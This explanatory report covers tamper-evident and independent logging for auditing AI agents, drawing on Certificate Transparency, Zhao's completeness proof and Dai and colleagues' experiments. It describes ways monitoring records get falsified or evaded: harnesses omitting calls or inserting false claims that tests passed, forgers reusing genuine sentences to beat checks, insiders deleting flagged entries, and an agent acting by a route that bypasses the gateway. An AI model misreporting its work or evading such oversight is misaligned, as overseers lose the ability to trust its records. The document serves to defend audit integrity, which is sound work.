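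Certificate authorities submit their certificates to several public logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, in which its operator promises to add the certificate within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. Major browsers reject certificates that don't come with enough receipts. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* explains that this refusal is meant to force authorities to log every certificate they issue. An AI agent's shell command, by contrast, normally runs even if nobody has logged it.

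Monitors download the entries in Certificate Transparency logs, recompute the root hashes and compare them with the published checkpoints. Website owners use the same logs to look for certificates they never requested. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitor Cert Spotter, credits the system with exposing several certificate authorities that browsers then stopped trusting.

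Certificate Transparency logs fail fairly often. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which ended the log's working life.

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The log issued receipts for certificates it never added | 6 |
| The log added certificates too late | 5 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 5 |
| The log's checkpoints were inconsistent | 4 |
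| Data loss, an inconsistent entry, or a compromised key | 1 each |

Ayer did not trace any of them to an operator falsifying its log, although he lists four causes as unknown. The one security compromise matches DigiCert's shutdown of a log in May 2020 because flaws in its server-management software might have exposed the signing key (DigiCert, 2020). Some of the inconsistent checkpoints were accidental split views. In 2016 an operator reused a real log's key for a test log, and in 2020 an operator connected a test log to the real log's storage.

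Many of the failures happened because logs issue a receipt before they add the entry. Ayer recommends that a log withhold the receipt until it has signed and stored a root that covers the entry. He estimates that his recommendations, which also cover storage and protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Let's Encrypt (2025), a large certificate authority, describes a newer log design that removes the delay between receipt and entry. An operator of AI agents could likewise count a tool call as recorded only once a signed root covers it.

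New designs still need outside checks. In July 2025 Cloudflare withdrew its Raio logs from Chrome's approval process because parts of one log were missing. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, credited the Chrome team with finding the problem, but a member of that team replied that Ayer had found it.

### The log that one bit ruined

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alert about DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. The root Cert Spotter had computed from the first 65,569,149 entries did not match the root DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, where the log still served a certificate whose hash wasn't in the tree.

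DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before it signed the checkpoint. Ayer checked this by computing the correct hash and flipping its bits one at a time. When he flipped the lowest bit of the first byte, he got a hash that was in the tree and led to the signed root.

DigiCert could not repair the log without either finding a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which nobody knows how to do, or signing a second root for the same number of entries, which would have been a split view. The operator of an earlier log, Nimbus 2018, could instead correct the entries it served so that they matched the signed root, as Andrew Ayer pointed out on the mailing list where log operators and browser makers discuss such cases. O'Brien (2021) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that Chrome would retire Yeti 2022 on 21 July, and said there was no evidence that DigiCert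 was to blame. Existing certificates kept working because they also carried receipts from other logs.

The alert would have looked the same if DigiCert had been hiding a malicious certificate, but the hashes differed by only one bit, which pointed to a fault. Two unrelated SHA-256 hashes differ in about 128 of their 256 bits. The chance that a substituted certificate would give a hash exactly one bit away from the original is 256 in 2^256, or 1 in 2^248, which effectively rules out substitution. Somebody could in principle have flipped the bit on purpose, but that would have broken the log and left the certificate visible.

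Most faults leave no such clue. IPng, a small log operator, retired a log in September 2025 because a software bug had put incorrect data into its tree at two positions. The hashes alone could not have distinguished that bug from two deliberate substitutions, so investigators needed evidence from the software. Browser makers retire a log that can't be repaired, whatever the cause. They can do this because each certificate has receipts from more than one log. An AI operator with a single log would have no replacement if that log were ruined, and would probably be tempted to explain the mismatch away.

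### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues' *Agent Flight Recorder* brings these methods to AI agents. For each tool call, their prototype records:

- what the model proposed
- which rules checked the proposal
- which human approved it
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- which sources the agent had used
- which software versions were running
- who had delegated the task

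It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. For each batch of 100 events, with Merkle root M(t), the prototype computes

R(t) = H(M(t), R(t−1))

The operator posts each batch's root, R(t), to a blockchain with a pointer to the previous root. If the operator removes a whole batch, the pointers no longer match. If it posts two roots for the same batch from one account, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

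In the tampering tests, only anchoring exposed a fork, meaning a rival history that branches off from the recorded one. Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded and anchored one history, then used a separate recorder to create forks at ten positions. Each time, the fork's roots failed to match the anchored ones. The design almost guarantees this result, since different entries give different roots. Roots held by an auditor would have exposed the forks equally well, and the tests didn't compare anchoring with a timestamping authority or transparency log. The tests therefore support keeping roots outside the operator's control, but they don't support choosing a blockchain in particular.

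The system adds little time or storage per event. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging in the same test. The increase was therefore about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes, although Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as additions. Roughly one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds, because the system was sealing a batch and signing a blockchain transaction.

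Blockchain fees depend on how often the operator anchors its log. The prices below are for 100,000 events, on Ethereum itself and on a layer-2 network, a cheaper chain that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

| Events per batch | Open window at one event per second | Ethereum | Layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

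An agent that makes 100,000 calls a day could therefore have a window of about a minute and a half for $2.30 a day. These prices are projections. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network, then assumed a fee level and an Ether price of $2,500. Many layer-2 networks rely on one server to put transactions in order, and the window grows while that server is down.

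The detailed records also made investigation easier. In a simulated attack on an agent, a text search for rule checks in ordinary logs returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just the relevant one. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so investigators of real incidents may benefit less.

The blockchain holds only 32-byte roots, not the events. If the operator loses the events or refuses to hand them over, the anchor still proves that a log existed, but nobody can recompute a flag rate from it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their system can reveal a missing batch, but if the recorder never receives the 14:07 command, or drops it before sealing the batch, the anchored root will still verify.

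## Why an intact log can be incomplete, and what an independent recorder adds

Like anchoring, consistency proofs and witnesses cannot reveal a command run at 14:07 that the harness never logged. Zhao's proof that integrity is no substitute for completeness applies to any log that only the audited party writes, however good its cryptography.

### Two histories with the same log

Take the claim "no agent read a password file that day" and compare two possible histories:

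- In history 1, the agent makes 99,999 tool calls, none of which touches the password file. The harness logs them all.
- In history 2, the agent makes the same 99,999 calls and also reads the password file at 14:07. The harness logs everything except that command.

The two logs are identical byte for byte, so they have the same hashes, roots and checkpoints. Someone who reads only the log has to give the same answer in both cases. Because the claim is true in history 1 and false in history 2, answering either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of them. The reader can only safely answer that the log doesn't contain enough information to decide.

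Zhao turns this into a proof, using a model with three main assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them.
- It may leave out an action, but it never records an action that did not happen.
- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.

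Before looking at any records, the auditor fixes the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. A claim such as "our agent is safe" fails at this stage. For a claim that every action of some kind met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records cover every such action, and each action complied.
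- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one such action broke the policy.
- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the missing record.

A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one, in any history that fits the model. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another with one extra violation that the audited party left out of its records. The records are the same in both, so a sound rule that reads only those records cannot return "supported" for either. Checkpoints held by outsiders don't help, because they cover the same entries in both histories.

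The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, and one of them, that the audited party never invents an action, is doubtful because a harness can easily record things that never happened. The conclusion still holds without that assumption, because a harness that can also invent entries has more ways to produce the same records. But dropping the assumption does weaken a verdict of "contradicted" that relies on the agent's own entry, though few operators would invent a violation by their own agent. Soundness is also a strict standard, since it requires the rule to be right in every possible history, and evidence that falls short of it can still make an omission unlikely.

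### One exception can refute a claim

Refuting a claim is much easier than supporting it. Zhao illustrates this with a hypothetical case: a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. To make the statement checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each one was sent, a person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent logs its own actions, an authorisation server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries.

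| Email | What the auditor finds | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three logs agree, and a person approved the permission four seconds before delivery | Complied |
| tx-23 | Someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's entry names no permission, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
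| An unlogged email | The gateway has four emails from the agent's account and the agent's log has three | Undecidable |

The tx-23 email alone contradicts the firm's claim. Even if that email had been compliant, the claim would lack support until the auditor had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a permission.

The last row is the case from the first section, in which a shared account hides who sent the fourth email. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification. The agent may have sent the email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it. Zhao therefore recommends that the gateway record which program sent each email. If that program was the agent, the fourth email would also contradict the claim, because the server has no permission for it.

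An independent record therefore needs enough detail as well as coverage. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao's paper extends, measures the two separately. A log may show that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data that came back. Such a log scores well on coverage, but nobody can use it to reconstruct what the agent did.

Zhao did not test the method on real records. In the constructed case, the firm's own IT and identity teams supply the gateway and server logs. Those logs are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, but a customer who distrusts the whole firm gains little from them.

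Even a simple count of calls from outside the harness can improve a safety metric. In case A from the first section, the log has 98,000 calls, of which 150 are flagged. If its entries are correct, at least 150 calls were flagged, but the log alone gives no upper limit. If an independent recorder counted 100,000 calls, the log is missing 2,000, and the true flag rate is between 0.15% (if none of the missing calls were flagged) and 2.15% (if all of them were). This range is wide, but it includes the true rate of 0.25%, which readers had no reason to suspect from the published figure of 0.153%.

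### Harnesses usually keep the only record

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote, and one of these added a checksum that it also computed itself. The other thirteen had no such log. Under a finer classification, 14 of the 16 either kept no durable record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal operation.

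AI models did this reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. People rechecked 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, just under the 80% threshold Dai and colleagues had set, so the paper makes no claims about those properties. No person rechecked the verdicts on outside checking. The result of zero is still fairly credible, because two models from different companies reached it independently and the code is public.

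They then tested whether a hash chain would make a harness's record trustworthy. They added one to aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph claiming that the model had rerun the whole test suite and that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs because aider computed the hashes from the false record.

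SWE-agent's missing tool calls, by contrast, involved no tampering. In the 28 runs described in the first section, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, and SWE-agent's records lacked 37 of them (9%). Dai and colleagues traced 21 to replies that contained several calls and 14 to an argument that SWE-agent rejects. They could not explain the other two.

The effect on a safety metric depends on what the metric counts. SWE-agent did not run the rejected calls, so omitting them from the record would not change a count of executed commands. It would make a count of attempts too low. For example, if an agent tried to read a password file in a rejected reply, the attempt would be missing from the record. The gaps also depend on the model. With the same harness and tasks, 4 of 28 SWE-agent records were misleading when Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent, compared with 12 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 15 for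 GPT-5.5. Someone comparing how often these models attempt unsafe actions could mistake this difference in record-keeping for a difference in behaviour.

### Careful reading does not reveal the gaps

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can spot a false record from its contents. They ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, twice each, and made altered copies of 115 of the records. In each copy they removed one item, changed one (such as a failed test reported as passed) or added one that never happened. Three AI models and a group of volunteers read the original and altered copies in separate sessions.

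| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Originals it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many records. Among the readers that didn't flag a large share of the unaltered records, Claude Sonnet 5 did best, and it missed half of the alterations. If one record in a hundred were altered, only about one in twelve of its alarms would be correct.

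These results depend on how well the alterations were hidden, and cruder tampering would be easier to catch. Dai and colleagues revised their alteration program over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5 could no longer reliably pick the altered copy when it saw both versions side by side. Its accuracy fell from 84% to 58%. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked the altered copy 61% of the time, so the final copies contained some faint clues.

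Omissions were especially hard to detect. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek did worse, flagging 8 of 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones. DeepSeek also flagged 11 of the 14 records with the invented paragraph about passing tests, the same number as for honest records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14, yet when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times. Newer models may notice more clues in a record, but Zhao's two histories leave none.

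The models identified the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the harness's record, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But each model overestimated how much of its evidence had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An investigator can therefore get a correct and confident explanation from an AI model without learning whether the record is complete.

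### Keeping a second record outside the harness

The alternative, which is older than AI agents, is to compare the harness's record with one that somebody else wrote. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a network in which every computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives. Other computers can request that log and replay it on a reference copy of the software to see whether the results match. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) describes a recorder placed underneath the software instead. A virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, runs the program and records evidence that auditors can use later to check whether the program behaved as intended.

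Replay requires software that always responds to the same input in the same way. AI models often don't, so Dai and colleagues compare records instead of replaying them. Their method relies on two things every harness must do: call the model and act on its environment. They record both in a separate ledger:

1. At the model boundary, a proxy (a program that relays traffic) records every request from the harness and every reply from the model.
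2. At the environment boundary, the sandbox in which the agent works records every process that starts and every file that changes. Later versions also record each process's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded.
3. The recorder chains the ledger's rows with hashes, and a public service timestamps the latest row.
4. Another small program copies the harness's record while the harness is writing it, which exposes later edits.

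After the run, software divides the harness's record into units, such as one piece of model text, one tool call's arguments or one tool output. It then compares these units with the ledger. A unit found only in the ledger is an omission, and a unit found only in the record is a fabrication or a changed entry. If the harness had skipped the 14:07 command, the model's request for it would still be in the ledger.

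Each record format needs its own short rule for finding the units, plus exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes. The exemptions depend on where the text appears, not on its wording, because a forger could copy any permitted wording.

Dai and colleagues tested the comparison under increasingly realistic conditions:

| Records tested | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
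|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifying its own record | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, under the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

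The DeepSeek result overstates how well the method works, because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after seeing those records. With only the exemptions they had named in advance, the check would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The GPT-5.5 test on three harnesses is better evidence, because they had fixed every rule before the first run. The rules were also strict enough to flag mismatches, since the software flagged all 199 unaltered records when it compared them with the ledger from a different task.

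The search for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms in 84 unaltered records, but if the records are independent, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is still about 3.5%, or 350 false alarms in 10,000 runs. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the same 84 records, all because SWE-agent had dropped calls. Those findings were correct, but an investigator would still have had to work out that a software fault had caused them.

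The comparison also has to hold up against a forger who knows how it works. Dai and colleagues gave an AI model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to slip one false entry into each of 100 records. The check caught all 65 entries that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record, because it tests only whether the text occurs somewhere in the ledger. If an agent truthfully reported "all tests pass" in the morning, a forger could therefore paste in that sentence after a failure in the afternoon.

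A stricter version allows each recorded sentence to match only one entry. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. Reuse is probably a bigger problem in long runs, which contain more genuine sentences to copy, but none of the test runs lasted longer than seven minutes.

### When the model receives the same false result

A harness can also send the model false results. Suppose a test fails, and the harness changes the result to "passed" before sending it to the model and saving it. The proxy then records the false result too, so the model side of the ledger matches the harness's record.

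Dai and colleagues staged this case in 14 runs. In 11 of them, a test failed and the modified harness replaced the result. The environment side of the ledger recorded the real exit codes, which exposed the false result in all 11. The same check flagged none of 14 normal runs.

In two of the runs, the fault was still in the code at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly reported this when it read only the harness's record, but changed its answer to "fixed" on both runs when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they illustrate the danger of treating text as confirmed because it appears in a second record when both copies come from the same source.

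An exit code shows whether a program reported success, but not what it printed. This matters most for the last tool output of a run, which the harness may never send to the model. If it doesn't, the proxy has no copy to compare with the record, and only the exit code can expose a change to that output. One of the two alterations that the checks missed in the main GPT-5.5 test was of this kind.

### Where to put the recorder

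No single position covers everything an agent does.

| Position | What the recorder can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy between harness and model | The model's requests and replies, and the tool outputs it receives | What really ran, and any output the harness never sends to the model |
| Sandbox | Processes, exit codes and changed files | The contents of a program's output, and files that a running program only reads |
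| Model provider | Its own copy of each call to the model | Everything that happens outside those calls |
| Gateway to a service such as email | Every action that passes through the gateway | Actions by another route, and who acted if an account is shared |

If the agent runs a script that opens the password file, the sandbox recorder logs that the script started but may not log which files it read. The proxy records the file's contents only if the harness sends them back to the model. A mail gateway records nothing if the agent sends its message through a webmail page in a browser.

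*HANSARD* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, places recorders at five points: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each recorder numbers the entries on its channel. If entry 58,800 later disappears, the jump from 58,799 to 58,801 reveals the loss. But an action that never reaches the recorder gets no number, so it leaves no gap. *HANSARD* acknowledges that channels without a recorder remain a weakness.

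The recorder also has to be out of the harness's reach. In the first version of Dai and colleagues' experiment, both parts of the ledger used the same database account and the harness inherited the login details, so it could have added false rows that seemed to come from the sandbox. None of the five harnesses did. For the main GPT-5.5 test, they used separate accounts and blocked the harness's network access except through the proxy. No outside connection succeeded on any of the 84 runs.

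This isolation added little computing time, since the proxy took only about a millisecond per call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, but this would have been 1.08 times if the recorder had not saved every rewrite of the harness's files. Isolation can also change the behaviour under test. When Dai and colleagues repeated the aider experiment in isolation, aider could no longer download a list of model settings and fell back to a much lower limit on output. Seven runs ended after one call, so the researchers had to supply the missing setting and run the experiment again.

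### Who controls the recorder

These precautions protect the ledger from the harness but not from the operator, who owns the database and can remove its safeguards. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that the operator is honest. To test that assumption for the model calls, they retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the main GPT-5.5 test. Each copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and the checks gave the same findings with either version. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls, though every copy matched.

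The provider's copies help protect against manipulation when one company runs an agent on another company's model. They protect outsiders much less when an AI developer publishes safety metrics for agents running on its own models, because the provider and the operator are the same company. The copies also contain nothing from the environment, so they would not have exposed the false test results.

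Haeberlen and colleagues describe a similar limit in computer networks. If a faulty computer sends an incriminating message only to a colluding computer, which hides it, the computers working correctly cannot prove the fault. They add that comparing logs does not reveal whether a computer reported the outside world correctly. For example, a faulty weather station can log a light breeze as a gale, and detecting the error requires another station nearby or a satellite image.

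Special hardware could reduce the need to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway for tool calls in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement identifying the code it is running. An outsider could then check that the gateway was running the published software, with recording switched on. They have not built this, and they note that a stolen signing key or a channel outside the protected area would defeat it.

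Even a gateway that logs accurately records only what passes through it. Zhao therefore treats independent records as necessary but not sufficient, and says an auditor would also need other safeguards, such as a gateway that no action can bypass. Dai and colleagues came close to this by confining short coding tasks to a sandbox with one exit, but they tested only 14 tasks under a single operator. An agent that browses the web, sends email and hands work to other agents needs many more exits, each with its own recorder.

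Standards work does not yet require a second recorder. *AUDITA* (2026), which builds on PeerReview to audit multi-agent systems, describes a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, for hash-chained records of agents' actions. The draft provides for only one writer. Zhao suggests that guidance should ask each operator to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely.

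## Reconciling the log with the source systems

A second record helps only if someone compares it with the log. Reconciliation means checking two records of the same events against each other, in both directions, and explaining every difference, as an accountant does with a firm's cash book and bank statement. For an AI agent, the two records could be the harness's log and the log of a gateway that carries the agent's tool calls and is run by another team.

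### From two records to a list of differences

The operator first fixes the period and the cut-off. A call that starts at 23:59:59 by the harness's clock may reach the gateway at 00:00:01 by the gateway's clock, and would then look like a missing record on one day and an extra one on the next. The simplest remedy is to use one clock, for example the gateway's, and to assign each log entry to the same day as the gateway record it matches. The cut-off is the time after which late entries no longer count, say 06:00 the next morning. An operator who sets it after seeing the data could choose the hour that gives the most flattering rate.

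The harness log and the gateway's record need the same identifier for each call, because matching by time and content fails when an agent runs one command three times in a second. The gateway should create the identifier and return it with the result, so that the harness can copy it into the log. If the harness assigned identifiers itself, it could give two calls the same number. Retries also need an attempt number, since the gateway may receive two requests for what the harness logs as one call.

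The next step is to compare totals, because a plain count misses errors that cancel out. If a collector loses 2,000 of 100,000 entries and sends 2,000 others twice, the log still has 100,000 lines and matches the gateway's count. A control total adds up one field across all records, such as the number of bytes each tool returned. Both systems compute it separately, and replacing 2,000 records with copies of others would almost certainly change it. Totals by hour, machine and tool also help locate a loss. If all 2,000 missing calls fall between 14:00 and 15:00, an outage is likely, whereas losses spread over the whole day suggest a filter or a limit on record length.

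The operator then compares individual records in both directions, looking for gateway calls missing from the log and log entries with no matching gateway call. Dai and colleagues also compared harness records with a separate ledger in both directions. Where both systems have a record, the operator compares the contents too.

Each difference then gets a class, which determines how it affects the metric.

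| Class | How it appears | Treatment in the flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The entry reaches the log after the cut-off | Add it to its own day in a dated revision |
| Duplicate | Two log entries share an identifier and attempt number | Count it once |
| Missing | The gateway has a record and the log has none | Keep the call in the denominator, with its label unknown |
| Invented | The log has an entry and the gateway has none | Exclude it until someone explains it |
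| Altered | The identifiers match but the contents differ | Treat the label as unknown until someone establishes which version is right |

Assigning a discrepancy to a class requires evidence. An entry that staff expect to turn up tomorrow is still missing, not late, until it does. Classing an entry as "invented" also needs care, because the agent may really have made the call by a route that avoids the gateway, which would be a worse sign for the agent's safety than a harness bug.

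Some differences will remain unexplained, and the operator should publish their number beside the metric. In case A, the operator would report "150 flagged calls among 98,000 logged, with 2,000 gateway calls unmatched".

### Telling silence from loss

If a log has no entries after 14:07, either the agent stopped working or its entries stopped arriving. Sequence numbers, which *HANSARD*'s recorders also use, help distinguish the two cases because a jump in the numbers shows that an entry is missing.

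The source has to assign each entry a sequence number before the entry goes into any buffer. A collector that numbers entries on arrival will produce a series without gaps, however many entries the buffer dropped. Each source also needs its own series and a new session number after every restart. Otherwise a counter that returns to 1 looks like a run of duplicates, and nobody notices if the last entries before the restart never arrived.

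A gap becomes visible only when a later entry arrives. If the connection fails for good after entry 58,800, the collector is left with an unbroken series that simply ends. A heartbeat closes this hole. It is a short message that the source sends at fixed intervals, even when idle, with the highest number it has assigned so far. Suppose the collector's last stored entry is 58,800:

| What arrives at 14:10 | What the collector can conclude |
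|---|---|
| A heartbeat with the number 58,800 | Nothing new has happened |
| A heartbeat with the number 58,950 | 150 entries are lost or still on their way |
| No heartbeat | The source is down or cut off, and the number of missing entries is unknown |

The heartbeat should go through the same queue as the entries. A separate health signal can keep arriving while the queue is stuck.

Neither method helps with events that the source never tries to log, since those get no number. Datadog Security Labs found this problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, where changes to certain agent settings did not produce the expected log entries. The researchers noticed because they had made the changes themselves and knew which entries to look for. They reported four missing event types to Microsoft and later found that two were again not appearing consistently.

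### Comparing large sets cheaply

To compare one agent's records for a day, two systems can exchange full lists of hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, 100,000 records take 3.2 MB. With billions of records in different data centres, a full exchange uses a lot of bandwidth, and three methods use less.

The least demanding method is an order-independent set hash. Each system hashes every record and adds the hashes together, keeping the remainder after division by a very large number. Addition gives the same result in any order, so the gateway and the log can be compared even though they received the calls in different sequences. Two hash chains would have different heads in that case. If the totals match, the systems can stop after exchanging one number. If they don't, the totals don't show which records differ.

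Some designs combine the hashes with XOR, a bitwise operation in which equal values cancel, so a record that appears twice has no effect on the result. If anyone might cheat, the total has to be much longer than an ordinary hash, because someone who can craft many records can find a set with a matching total far more easily than they could find an ordinary hash collision.

A Merkle tree over key ranges locates the differences. The trees in earlier sections ordered records by arrival, but here both systems sort records by identifier and divide the identifiers into fixed ranges. They compare the root hashes, then the hashes of the two halves, and repeat this within any half whose hashes differ. Finding one missing record among 100,000 takes about 17 steps and 34 hashes, or roughly 1 KB.

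This works best when the missing records are close together, as after a single outage. If 2,000 missing records are scattered at random, nearly every large range contains one, so the systems exchange about 25,000 hashes (0.8 MB), a quarter of the full list.

Eppstein, Goodrich and colleagues (2011), in *What's the Difference?*, describe a method whose cost depends on the number of differences and hardly at all on the size of the sets. It uses an invertible Bloom lookup table, a small table in which a fixed rule assigns every identifier to several cells. Each cell holds three numbers:

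- how many records the rule has put there
- the combined value of their identifiers
- the combined value of the identifiers' hashes

The gateway and the log each enter their records in tables of the same size, and one subtracts the other's table from its own. Records that both systems hold cancel out, leaving only the differences.

Take a table with four cells and a rule that puts each identifier in two of them. For readability, the cells here contain ordinary sums. The gateway has calls 58,800 and 58,811, which the log lacks, and the log has an entry 90,002 that the gateway lacks. The rule puts 58,800 in cells 1 and 3, 58,811 in cells 3 and 4, and 90,002 in cells 2 and 4. Subtracting the log's table from the gateway's leaves:

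| Cell | Count | Sum of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 58,800 |
| 2 | −1 | −90,002 |
| 3 | 2 | 117,611 |
| 4 | 0 | −31,191 |

The differences come out one at a time:

1. Cell 1 contains a single record, so 58,800 is missing from the log. Removing it from cell 3 as well leaves a count of 1 and a sum of 58,811 there.
2. Cell 3 now gives 58,811 as the second missing call. Removing it from cell 4 leaves a count of −1 and a sum of −90,002.
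3. Cells 2 and 4 both give 90,002, and the minus sign means that only the log has it. Removing it empties the table.

Cell 4 started with a count of zero because its one missing record and one extra record cancelled out. Similarly, a cell with two missing records and one extra record would have a count of 1 and look as if it held a single missing record. Checking the combined hash, the third number in each cell, catches this mistake.

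Sometimes the process gets stuck because no cell holds a single record, and the systems have to try again with a larger table. When there are many differences, one and a half to two cells per difference are usually enough. The 2,000 differences in case A would therefore need 3,000 to 4,000 cells, whether the log held 100,000 entries or 100 million. The systems have to choose the table's size before they know how many differences there are, so Eppstein and colleagues also give a way to estimate that number first.

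All these methods compare only what goes into the hash. If the systems hash only identifiers, an entry with altered contents still matches. To detect the change, the systems have to hash the contents too, in a canonical form that both can produce.

### How missing calls affect the flag rate

Suppose the gateway counted N calls, the log holds matching entries for L of them, and f of those entries have a flag. If the labels in the log are correct, the true rate lies between

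f / N, if none of the missing calls were flagged, and

(f + N − L) / N, if all of them were.

In case A this gives 150 / 100,000 and 2,150 / 100,000, the range of 0.15% to 2.15% from the previous section. The width of this range equals the share of calls that are missing, so losing 2% of the records makes the rate uncertain by two percentage points, eight times the true rate of 0.25%.

The usual shortcut is to divide by the number of records that arrived, which gives 150 / 98,000, or 0.153%. This assumes that the 2,000 missing calls had the same flag rate as the others, in which case about three of them would have been flagged, but in case A 100 of them were.

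The length limits and deliberate deletions mentioned in the first section are reasons to expect such a difference. Another is that an agent that does something unusual may crash the process that writes its log. The 98,000 surviving records cannot show whether any of this happened, because they contain no information about the other 2,000.

The gateway's copy of the missing calls may show how many should have been flagged. If the gateway kept the full contents, the operator can run the monitor on the 2,000 missing calls, find the 100 flagged ones and report 250 / 100,000. If people have to judge each call, they can review a random sample of the missing ones. If they flag 10 out of 200, the 95% interval for the share flagged is about 2.4% to 9.0%, or 48 to 180 of the 2,000 calls, which puts the overall rate between 0.20% and 0.33%. If the gateway recorded only the name of each tool, and 1,500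 of the missing calls used a tool that the monitor never flags, at most 500 can have been flagged, and the upper limit on the overall rate falls to 0.65%.

Case B passes all these checks. The gateway counted 100,000 calls and the log holds 100,000 entries with the same identifiers, no gaps and the same byte totals. Both ends of the range are 0.15%, so reconciliation makes the wrong figure look exact. The gateway never recorded the monitor's verdicts, so comparing its records with the log cannot reveal the 100 false labels.

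The monitor could keep a control total of its verdicts. If it issued 250 flags and the log contains 150, somebody or something changed the labels afterwards. But if the monitor gave those 100 calls the wrong label to begin with, its total would also be 150, and someone would have to classify the calls again to find the error.

### How much difference to tolerate

Two busy systems rarely agree exactly, so operators set a tolerance below which they don't investigate. A tolerance of 1% allows 1,000 missing calls in 100,000, four times the number of flagged calls. An insider who deleted just the 100 flagged records from case A would leave 99,900 entries and a rate of 0.15%. The two counts would differ by only 0.1%, so operators wouldn't investigate.

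The operator should therefore set the tolerance according to how precise the metric must be. To keep the range no wider than 0.05 percentage points, the operator can leave at most 50 calls in 100,000 unexplained. For a count of severe incidents, the right tolerance is probably zero, since one missing record could be the incident. The limit should also apply to the total number of differences rather than the net difference, because otherwise 2,000 missing entries and 2,000 duplicates would cancel out and count as perfect agreement.

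Heavy load can push losses far beyond any reasonable tolerance. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, an agent's audit log captured everything when actions ran one after another, but lost entries when several processes wrote to it at once:

| Processes writing at once | Entries lost |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

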